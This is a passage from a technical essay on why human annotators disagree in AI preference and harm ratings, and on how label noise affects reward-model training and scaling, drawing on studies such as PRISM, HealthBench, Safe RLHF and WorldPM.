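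Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 0 to 100. They found 683 instances where the same annotator had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them, or 20 percent, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100.

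The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand and judged 57 percent to be non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers people give without holding an opinion. Another 32 percent were preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot, as with the role-model question. About 9 percent looked like task confusion or careless reading, and one case looked like a real but still unformed view. These shares apply only to unstable ratings, and four out of five repeated ratings were reasonably stable. The researchers also used the content of the prompt to sort the cases, so the finding that unstable ratings of greetings are always non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

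The wording of prompts also affected ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that made the same request in different words in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same annotator's ratings of such prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

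Inattention could explain some of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. It is less certain how far the results apply to preference pairs, because choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than rating one on a 100-point scale. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

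Unsettled preferences create a different problem from the one Ball describes. If people have no lasting view of a pair, their disagreement cannot reflect two sets of values that are both right. Better models could not predict their choices, but that failure would not matter, because there would be no preference to learn.

### Physicians and missing information

Medicine offers a test of whether experts disagree because the questions are inherently hard. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each case consisted of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and most cases had two judges. The judges disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

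Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variance in the judgements by source. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they generally are, accounted for 2.4 percent, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. They assign the remaining 81.8 percent to the individual case and conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural".

The 81.8 percent is a share of the variance in the judgements, not a measure of disagreement. It includes cases where both physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and that another did not. Two physicians disagree about 22 percent of the time, which corresponds to a variance within cases of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, more than a quarter of the 81.8 percent reflects differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

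Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance in disagreement. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and numerical representations of the text added little or nothing. But disagreement that these features don't explain may still be reducible. With two judges, a case either produces disagreement or it doesn't, and much of that outcome is chance. If every case had exactly a 22 percent risk of disagreement, no feature of the cases could explain any of the variance, yet a change in procedure might still halve the risk.

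No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot be used to measure how much of the disagreement came from physicians who would judge differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this inconsistency could account for 20 to 40 percent of the unexplained variance. They base this on a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in only 53 percent of a class of borderline breast biopsies.

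Their clearest result concerns missing information. For 8,526 cases, a separate panel process had already recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that physicians can agree on a good answer to an open medical question, such as an answer that explains what is not yet known. But if a patient leaves out their age or current medication, physicians have to guess, and they guess differently.

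Borgohain and Mariathas play down this result because the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4 percent of the variance in disagreement. The rates in the table suggest a larger practical effect. If the conversations with missing information had produced as little disagreement as the others, total disagreement in these cases would have fallen from about 19 to 13 percent, a drop of nearly a third. That assumes the missing information caused the difference, which an observational study can't establish. Conversations that lack context may also be judged on harder criteria, such as whether the model asked the right follow-up question. Still, a third is a lot for a single cause, and it contradicts the idea that expert disagreement comes entirely from the subject itself.

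### Discussion and extra votes

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers and hired annotators compared short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same trained model, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed about 95 percent of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with each other.

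The researchers did not measure the same comparisons before and after discussion, so the jump to 95 percent may not be due to discussion alone. They may have discussed pairs with a clear answer that one of them had missed. People who have talked are also no longer independent judges, and a colleague may give way without being convinced. The figure shows that a small group with a shared goal can reach near-consensus on summaries, but not how often discussion would change a crowdworker's mind or whether the effect would carry over to new pairs.

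Extra votes also raised agreement. A single annotator's choice matched a researcher's 72 percent of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators matched it 77 percent of the time. If researchers and annotators come from the same pool, the mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips from the previous section would leave agreement at 72 percent, while all pairs being equally contested would raise it to about 78 percent. The observed 77 percent is closer to the second figure, which suggests that on many disputed pairs a real majority favored one summary. Stiennon and colleagues give these figures only for the part of their data with enough shared comparisons, and for most pairs they preferred to collect one vote and cover more pairs.

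### Asking two questions instead of one

Sometimes a single question forces annotators to weigh two goals against each other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other complies with a complete, well-organised response. An annotator who must pick the better answer has to decide how much safety matters relative to following the request.

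Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge answers from the same model, changing only whether they asked one overall question or separate questions about helpfulness and safety. The crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time on the overall question, 69.00 percent on helpfulness, and 66.53 percent on safety. By the bounds in the previous section, the ceiling for predicting one annotator's choice is between 62 and 74 percent for the overall question and between 69 and 81 percent for helpfulness.

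The two questions leave open how much safety should count against helpfulness. Dai and colleagues move that decision from the annotators to the developers, who set a limit on expected harm and train the policy to be as helpful as possible within it. This makes the decision explicit and the same for every pair. Annotators still disagree on about a third of the comparisons for each question, so conflicting goals explain only part of the disagreement.

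### Replacing a judgement with a rule

Ball's own annotation study is the best argument that guidelines make a difference. Five annotators assessed 500 model outputs under three conditions. They reached a kappa of 0.42 when asked whether an output was good medical advice, and 0.73 when asked whether it recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons not to use them. Kappa rose to 0.98 when they ran a program that checked the output against a written policy and reported the result.

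Each condition in the study asked a different question, so the results do not show that people came to agree about good medical advice. The more specific question is easier to answer consistently, but it covers less of what matters. An answer can recommend only approved drugs, mention every contraindication and still be bad advice, for instance by treating the wrong illness.

Annotators who run the same program will report the same result, even if the program applies the wrong rule. As with the automatic checks described earlier, the judgement is made by whoever wrote the rule rather than by the annotators, so the figure of 0.98 doesn't really measure human agreement.

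Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The first condition had 63.2 percent agreement, which allows a kappa of at most 0.26 if the answers were yes or no. A kappa of 0.42 would require either more than two possible answers, which the description of the study does not mention, or a different way of calculating agreement.

CAPE is also the name of the training method that Ball proposes, which checks a model's outputs against explicit written requirements. Explicit criteria get a fairer test where no program can check those requirements. There, experts used detailed rubrics to judge whether arguments were sound, mathematical proofs were valid and code was correct. Their kappas were 0.73, 0.71 and 0.68 respectively. Ball treats a value above 0.7 as the sign that a rubric is precise enough, so the rubric for code falls just short of CAPE's own standard. All three values are well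 above the 0.42 for the open question, though they concern different material, and far below 0.98. Experts can evidently disagree this much even when a correct answer exists, as Ball holds it does for proofs and code.

Ball accepts that some questions, such as whether prose is beautiful or a joke is funny, are subjective in any context, but considers them a small part of what goes wrong when companies deploy models. If that is right, only a small part of the work involves disagreement that guidelines cannot reduce.

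### When agreement hides real differences

Higher agreement is not always an improvement. If a guideline told annotators to prefer the shorter answer whenever both were correct, they would soon agree more often, but the data would no longer show that some of them still preferred the longer one. Clearer instructions may reduce disagreements about length and formatting, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common, mainly by hiding preferences in this way.

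This objection is weaker when an intervention gives annotators new information. A physician who learns the patient's age can still disagree, and any rise in agreement comes from having less to guess. Asking separately about helpfulness and safety even preserves information that a single overall choice would lose. Discussion is a mixed case because it can reveal a factual error that one person missed, but it can also put pressure on annotators in the minority.

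Annotators may read "helpful" differently because they want different things from an assistant. Someone who wants emotional support, for example, may take the word to mean "emotionally supportive." Ghafouri and colleagues treat different readings of the word as a fault in the instructions, which developers should fix before they consider whether people's values differ. But defining "helpful" as "informative" could override that person's preference while appearing to clear up a misunderstanding.

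The choice of annotators can also hide differences. Stiennon and colleagues kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. This was reasonable because they had defined a good summary by their own judgement, but it makes their agreement figures weak evidence of how far readers in general would agree. For tasks where people may want different things, they recommend including people from the groups that the model will affect.

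Removing inconsistent annotators after the fact carries a similar risk. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. When they removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of the prompts. They take this as evidence that unstable answers bias the result towards leniency.

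Another possible explanation is that the filter may favour strict annotators over lenient ones, regardless of how carefully either group thinks, because someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Some of the changed verdicts would then reflect the loss of a real point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. In OpenAI's summarisation project, leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help, and training worked better with the labels that annotators had marked as uncertain than without them.

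## What a model can recover from inconsistent labels

Labels that are often wrong can still improve training, because with enough labels the errors partly cancel out. A model can average out random disagreement in this way, though it needs more labels to do so. Ball's claim that more computation amplifies noise instead of reducing error where annotators disagree is therefore mostly incorrect for random disagreement. The claim fits better where most annotators make the same mistake, or where a model trains too long on too few labels.

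### Averaging many labels

Suppose 65 percent of annotators prefer the polite email about the delayed assignment to the blunt one. Two annotators then disagree 45.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. A single label matches the majority's preference only 65 percent of the time, but the majority of 11 labels matches it about 85 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 99.9 percent. More labels don't reduce the disagreement, and no model can predict a single annotator's choice more than 65 percent of the time, but a model can still learn which email most annotators prefer.

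These figures assume that every label comes from a new, randomly drawn annotator, which is not true when a few regular workers supply most of the data.

A model can learn about as much from a hundred pairs of emails, each with one polite email, one blunt email and a single label, as from a hundred labels on one such pair, if it represents what the pairs have in common. A model that represents tone poorly will treat the pairs as unrelated and learn less from the same labels.

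### Irreducible and excess error

The training loss barely reflects this kind of learning. If a model gives the polite email a probability q, its average loss on new labels is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q equals p. For p = 0.65, the minimum is 0.647. This is the irreducible error measured as log loss, and any loss above it is excess error.

| Probability the model gives the polite email | Average loss | Excess error | How often it picks the majority's choice |
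|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.046 | Half the time |
| 0.51 | 0.687 | 0.040 | Always |
| 0.65 | 0.647 | 0 | Always |
| 0.95 | 1.082 | 0.434 | Always |

A model that learns everything about this pair lowers its loss by less than 7 percent compared with guessing, so the loss curve can be nearly flat even when learning is complete. The loss can even rise while the model still ranks the answers correctly, as the last row shows, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence.

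A plateau at 0.647 on this pair would mean that learning is complete, while a plateau at 0.69 would mean that nearly all of the excess error remains. Researchers need an independent estimate of the irreducible error, for example from repeated votes, to tell which case they are in.

Scaling laws for language models, which are formulas that researchers fit to the prediction errors of models of different sizes, often have a similar structure. They typically add a constant, which represents the unpredictability of text, to terms that shrink as models and data sets grow. Even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty whether "My favourite colour is" will continue with "blue" or "green", so the loss cannot fall below the constant. In the email example, the irreducible part is 93 percent of the loss from guessing, so even important progress looks small on a graph of the total loss.

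### How many extra labels noise costs

Suppose each pair has one right answer and each label is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others. Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The labels then average 1 − 2ρ, while the random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows. To keep the signal equally large relative to the random error, a developer needs roughly

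1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

times as many labels as without noise. At ρ = 0.35, that is about 11 times as many.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee with the same dependence on noise for DPO and several related methods. The trained model makes very few errors on clean test pairs as long as the noise rate ρ is far enough below one half, and the required gap shrinks as the number of labels grows. For poorly separated data, the required number of labels grows in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ρ)²), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly the model's internal representations cluster.

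The proof assumes that labels flip independently, that training stops after a limited number of steps, and that the representations form two clusters, each with its own correct short response. Comparisons of long answers are much less orderly. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of labels without proving that fewer would fail.

If the noise rate ρ is the same for every pair, the agreement rate A equals (1 − ρ)² + ρ². Then (1 − 2ρ)² equals 2A − 1, and the multiplier is 1/(2A − 1). When the noise rate varies between pairs, Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average rate. The agreement rate alone then doesn't determine the multiplier, for the same reason that it doesn't determine the accuracy ceiling. For the same A, a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips has a higher average noise rate than equally contested pairs, which raises the multiplier to 1/(2A − 1)².

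| Agreement rate | Labels needed if all pairs are equally contested | Labels needed if unanimous pairs are mixed with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 60% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 55% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The second column of multipliers applies to a learner that treats all labels alike. A learner that could identify the random labels and ignore them would need only the smaller number.

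At OpenAI's agreement rate of 72.6 percent, a model needs between 2.2 and 4.9 times as many labels as it would if annotators always agreed, which is expensive but affordable. Ball gives a range of 30 to 50 percent disagreement. The increase is similar at 30 percent and becomes infinite only at 50 percent.

### How disagreement shows the strength of a preference

Inconsistent choices also show how much better one email is than another, while perfectly consistent choices show only which is better. If every annotator always picks the polite email, training can keep increasing the reward difference, because each increase makes the recorded choices more probable. If 65 percent pick it, the best-fitting difference is 0.62, and if 95 percent do, it is 2.94.

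The size of the difference in quality between answers matters when the policy trains on average reward. One way of answering might usually be slightly better than another but occasionally much worse, so ranking the individual answers is not enough to determine which way is better overall.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for labels that also grade the strength of a preference. Their model learns thresholds on the reward difference that separate "slightly better" from "better" and so on. If it places every training example between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so training has no finite best solution. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

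Inferring the strength of a preference from annotator disagreement requires an assumption about why annotators disagree. If people choose less consistently when two answers are close in quality, a 65 percent majority indicates a weak preference. But if 65 percent of people strongly prefer the more polite answer and 35 percent strongly prefer the briefer one, the same majority reflects only how many people hold each preference. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 0.62 in both cases.

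Developers can also ask annotators how much better an answer is. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2, which uses seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact level 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. When the team instead trained reward models the ordinary way and fitted the thresholds between levels afterward, the best came within one level 48.7 percent of the time. Graded labels are therefore partly predictable, although annotators may use the same scale differently.

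### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can test how much noise a reward model tolerates by corrupting some of its training labels. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a share of the HelpSteer2 labels with random draws from the seven levels and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. They evaluated it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which test whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A random draw has a three in seven chance of reversing a preference, so replacing 25 percent of the labels reverses only about 11 percent of the preferences.

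| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed, approximately | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With three quarters of the labels replaced, the model kept about 65 percent of its original advantage over guessing on RewardBench. It lost nearly all of that advantage only when every label was random. HelpSteer2 already contained disagreement before these labels were corrupted.

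The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 may partly be variation between training runs. In a second experiment, the team moved labels up or down by one level, which changes the strength of a preference but never reverses it. The RewardBench average was 0.808 with 75 percent of labels shifted and 0.846 with all shifted, so a difference of almost four points can evidently arise without a clear relation to the amount of noise.

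In an earlier study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30 percent of the labels in four public data sets. Their reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that peaked at 65 percent accuracy and kept 78.9 percent of that would score about 51 percent, having lost almost everything it had learned.

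Shen and colleagues also found that flipped labels mainly moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. This happens because flipping labels at rate ρ changes the probability that a label favors the first answer from p to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. At ρ = 0.3, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.38. The model should become less confident, but its ranking should stay the same until half the labels are flipped. With finite data, however, the smaller gap is harder to detect.

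The 78.9 percent result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Im and Li cite estimates that 25 to 30 percent of the labels in that collection are noisy. If 25 percent are wrong at the start, flipping 30 percent of all labels at random leaves 40 percent wrong. By the formula above, the number of labels required then rises from 4 times to 25 times the number required without noise. A data set can therefore seem fragile because its labels were already noisy before the experiment.

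Different models also learn different amounts from the same corrupted labels. Im and Li trained language models to recognise statements that express particular attitudes, with up to half of the labels flipped. Accuracy remained stable at higher noise rates for an attitude whose positive and negative examples had clearly different internal representations. For an attitude with less distinct examples, accuracy soon began to decline almost linearly as noise increased.

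Of the three Llama models compared, a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both attitudes and an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did best. For the harder attitude, the distance between the average representations of positive and negative examples was 3.3 in the smallest model, 5.1 in the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned one. Better representations helped the models tolerate noise rather than amplify it. However, three models and two attitudes are too few to establish a general effect of size.

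The training method also matters. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons with 10 to 40 percent label noise. Their method builds the reward from a sparse set of non-negative features, so fewer accidental patterns can influence it. At 40 percent noise, it performed about as well as standard training did at 10 to 20 percent. Because their method reduced error with equally noisy labels, at least part of the standard model's error was excess error.

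### Models compared with single annotators

A model that has averaged many people's labels can agree with an outside judge more often than an individual labeler does. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic researchers, crowdworkers and reward models on about 320 test pairs. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This can happen if both groups broadly agree on what makes an answer good and the crowdworkers make individual errors that the model does not copy.

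The comparison is weak evidence by itself. With 320 pairs, an agreement rate near 63 percent has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so a slight difference could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues also suspected that these pairs were a poor sample, because the model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their model scored 86 percent, while another research group reported a human average of 75 percent. This gap is much larger, but the people tested were not the crowdworkers whose labels trained the model.

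*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 468 online workers. The workers and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rated how well 900 answers from AI assistants supported users' control over their own decisions. Each answer received an average of 5.2 human ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human rating, but only 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others.

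The worker's target was slightly noisier because it left out one rating, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers looked at cases where people and models disagreed and usually sided with the models. They suggest that workers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time on each answer. Like the speech score SCOREQ, o3 came closer to a group's average view than a typical member did. But o3 had not trained on these ratings, so the result does not show what a reward model would learn from them.

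The result also does not show that o3 judged the answers correctly. Language models agreed with each other more closely (alphas from 0.718 to 0.797) than o3 agreed with people. Random variation in the human average could explain some of the difference, but the models may also share errors that people do not make.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

More votes remove random errors but strengthen errors that most annotators share. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead links, apparently because few people checked them. By the same arithmetic as in the email example, if 65 percent of annotators prefer the answer with the dead link, it will win a majority of 101 labels 99.9 percent of the time.

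Bai and colleagues' reward model made three confident mistakes in which it preferred a well-written but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of these answers confidently explained American presidential elections but gave the wrong number of electors. Crowdworkers who rewarded polish without checking facts could have taught the model this preference. Another possible reason, suggested by Bai and colleagues, is that people wrote these test answers, while the reward model had trained only on answers written by models.

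Accuracy below 50 percent is a sign of such systematic errors, since random noise only pushes accuracy towards 50 percent. Duan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The standard model picked the better answer only 33.6 percent of the time, and its scores had a 0.488 correlation with answer length. Their method reduced the correlation to 0.123 without any instruction about length. Annotators may have favored long answers, or the model may have learned to use length as a shortcut. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a training method can reduce a bias without new labels.

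Noise is also a bigger problem on hard pairs than its average rate suggests. Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong on the easiest four fifths of pairs and 45 percent are wrong on the hard pairs that remain. Under the formula, the average noise rate of 13 percent requires less than twice as many labels as noise-free data would, but the rate on the hard pairs requires 100 times as many. A model can therefore have good overall accuracy while having learned little about the comparisons that matter most, those between two strong answers.

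Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. They point out that good answers are harder to tell apart, closer together in quality and rarer in the training data. Collecting more comparisons between good answers could fix the last of these problems.

Label noise can lower accuracy more on hard pairs even when the noise is unrelated to difficulty. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of their labels at random, accuracy fell by 2 points on RewardBench's safety questions and by 9 on its difficult chat questions.

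Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that noise in preference data depends on the example, since complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Using software that flags suspicious labels, they estimate noise at 39 percent in HH-RLHF and 48 percent in SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit answers. These estimates are uncertain because a flagged label may express a minority taste, and a weak model's predictions will conflict with many correct labels. If 48 percent of labels really were wrong at random, the formula would require more than 500 times as many labels.

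Pan and colleagues also argue that standard training forces a reward model to memorize wrong labels. They divide the expected loss on an example into

(1 − ρ) × loss on the true label + ρ × loss on a wrong label

This does not by itself imply memorization. With ρ = 0.35 and log loss, the sum is smallest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.65, so it still ranks the pair correctly. Memorization requires a model that can fit each label separately. This is easier when a large model trains on a small data set many times, because it can then give every recorded choice a probability near 1, including the wrong ones. Bai and colleagues usually trained their reward models on each comparison only once.

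Pan and colleagues flipped some of the training labels but left the test labels alone. They then trained small networks on fixed text representations for up to 600 passes, stopping early if progress ended. Standard training produced the largest squared error of all the methods they compared on each of three data sets. On a safety data set, it explained 64 percent of the variation in the test labels, while their own method explained 77 percent. Their method ignores labels that contradict those of similar examples, which works well when the contradictions are known errors but could also discard a minority's real preferences.

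Larger language models did not make the noise worse in these tests. With standard training on the same safety data, representations from a 72-billion-parameter model explained 69 percent of the variation, compared with 65 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. Extra computation is more likely to amplify noise when developers use it to train repeatedly on the same labels. They can limit this effect by stopping earlier or collecting new comparisons.

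## Whether more data and larger reward models reduce the error

More labels and larger reward models usually reduce the error, even when a third of the labels favour the worse answer. The gains are often large on questions with a right answer but smaller on open-ended human preferences, where a model ten times larger gains two or three percentage points. The largest study that found no gain from extra data on such preferences used different groups of people for its training and test labels, and that difference explains more of the result than noise does.

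### The first scaling curves

Bai and colleagues mostly trained in a single pass over the data, so a reward model's accuracy partway through training shows roughly what a smaller data set would have achieved. Accuracy rose about log-linearly with the number of labels, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The same was true of model size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The trends were steadier for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for a mixture of the two, and less regular on some other data, such as OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

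The mixture also showed that some labels only seem to contradict each other. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness, because the helpfulness labels reward compliance and the harmlessness labels often reward refusal. When Bai and colleagues trained larger models, accuracy improved on both sets at once and depended less on their proportions. Larger models can presumably tell more reliably which requests call for a refusal, so they can fit both sets of labels better than small models can.

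Accuracy can't rise log-linearly forever, because it can't exceed the ceiling that the labels set. These 2022 curves show only that the models had not clearly reached that ceiling.

### A test with 300,000 noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested the effect of noise under controlled conditions. They replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, and they grouped these answers into 300 separate pairs.

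In the noiseless version of the data, the answer with the higher gold reward always won. In the noisy version, the team drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so two answers with nearly equal scores were about equally likely to win. Of the 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless ones.

A noisy label differs from the noiseless one with probability min(p, 1 − p), so the 33.6 percent estimate of how often they differ is also an estimate of the Bayes error. No model could predict such labels correctly more than about 66.4 percent of the time. The bounds derived earlier imply that two independent labels for the same pair would disagree between 33.6 and 44.6 percent of the time, which is within Ball's range of 30 to 50 percent.

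The team then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They used best-of-N, which selects the answer the reward model scores highest out of N. They measured the gain as the selected answer's gold reward minus that of an average answer, and used the value of N that gave the largest gain. This peak gain in true quality is the quantity that scales in the study, not the accuracy in predicting labels, which the noise caps at 66.4 percent.

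With M as the number of comparisons, the peak gain closely followed

peak gain = a + b × √(log M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. On noiseless labels, the formula explained about 99 percent of the variation between training sizes for reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On noisy labels it explained about 95 percent for the smaller model and 96 percent for the larger. A formula with log M in place of its square root fitted the noisy results about equally well, while growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

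All four formulas grow without limit. Aouad and colleagues did not compare them with a curve that levels off, so their results show continued improvement up to 300,000 labels but do not rule out a plateau beyond that. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters only on noiseless labels, so their results do not show how label noise affects larger models.

### Why noise slows the gain without capping it

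The square root of a logarithm comes from the statistics of extreme values. The best of n independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, because ever better draws become ever rarer. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and a learner has no information about any others. If a share s of the answers is relevant to a new prompt, the gain can therefore be at most

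σ × √(2 log(1 + 2sM))

Noise does not change this limit, since it would hold even for someone who knew the exact quality of every answer in the data. A separate limit depends on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can come close to the limit with noisy labels. They consider a tournament in which every answer in a group is compared once with every other answer. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has about 775 answers. Each answer's quality is estimated from its share of wins in 774 noisy comparisons, so most of the errors cancel. For any fixed amount of noise, the loss compared with perfect labels shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

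The experiment was harder than this tournament because each answer appeared in only one pair. The reward models had to average out the noise across similar answers and prompts, as with the hundred pairs of emails in the previous section, and evidently did.

The improvement is slow, however. The term √(log M) rises from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000, so 500 times as many labels increase it by 40 percent. Another tenfold increase in labels would add only 9 percent. The same slow growth limits the effect of noise. According to the sample-size formula in the previous section, noise at this level multiplies the number of labels needed by about nine, but cutting 300,000 labels to a ninth would lower the term by only about 9 percent.

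Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy training needs more comparisons before it follows the predicted curve as closely as noiseless training does. They did not test this with larger data sets.

Like human disagreement, the synthetic noise is greater when answers are similar in quality. But all the labels come from a single gold reward, so they don't reflect lasting differences in taste between annotators. The random errors are also independent, unlike errors that many annotators share, such as a preference for answers with dead links. And a neural network's preferences may be easier for another network to learn than human preferences are.

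The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that random disagreement of 30 to 50 percent stops further progress, but it provides little evidence about differences in values. It also doesn't isolate the effect of extra labels. The team always added 300 pairs with each new prompt, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used real human judgements on a much larger scale. Users of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, vote answers up or down. The researchers paired answers to the same question that had different vote totals, and treated the one with the higher total as preferred. This produced about 15 million comparisons, which they used to train reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, with no model seeing a comparison twice.

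They measured the loss on twelve test sets from other sources:

| Type of test | What makes an answer better | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | The other answer has a planted error, is off topic or has a subtle flaw | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | It is correct, for example in mathematics or code | Loss fell on all six sets for the largest model and on none for the smallest |
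| Subjective (3 sets) | Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred it | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

On the subjective sets, the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model. Taken alone, this result looks like the plateau that Ball predicts.

The team suspects that style is responsible. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It soon agreed with voters 82 percent of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but started at only 57 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising, so the model was learning to judge answers by more than their length. If the people who label a test set tend to favour long answers, this improvement can lower the model's score on that test.

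To check the explanation, the team corrected the test results for style. For each test set, they fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from the reward model's scores and the responses' differences in length and formatting. After this correction, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter model on the sets labelled by people, but not on the one labelled by GPT-4. More training data still didn't improve the results, which the team calls an open question.

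### A noise limit, a mismatch or a biased test

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 million forum comparisons agreed with 63.1 percent of the Arena votes. The best of the models trained further on other preference data agreed with 68.3 percent, or 68.9 percent after the correction for style. Noise in the votes therefore did not stop the forum-trained models, since it would have stopped every other model at the same accuracy.

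The corrected results also show what each kind of scale contributes. In this table, "forum" means that the model had first trained on the StackExchange votes:

| Further training data | 7 billion | 7 billion, forum | 72 billion | 72 billion, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
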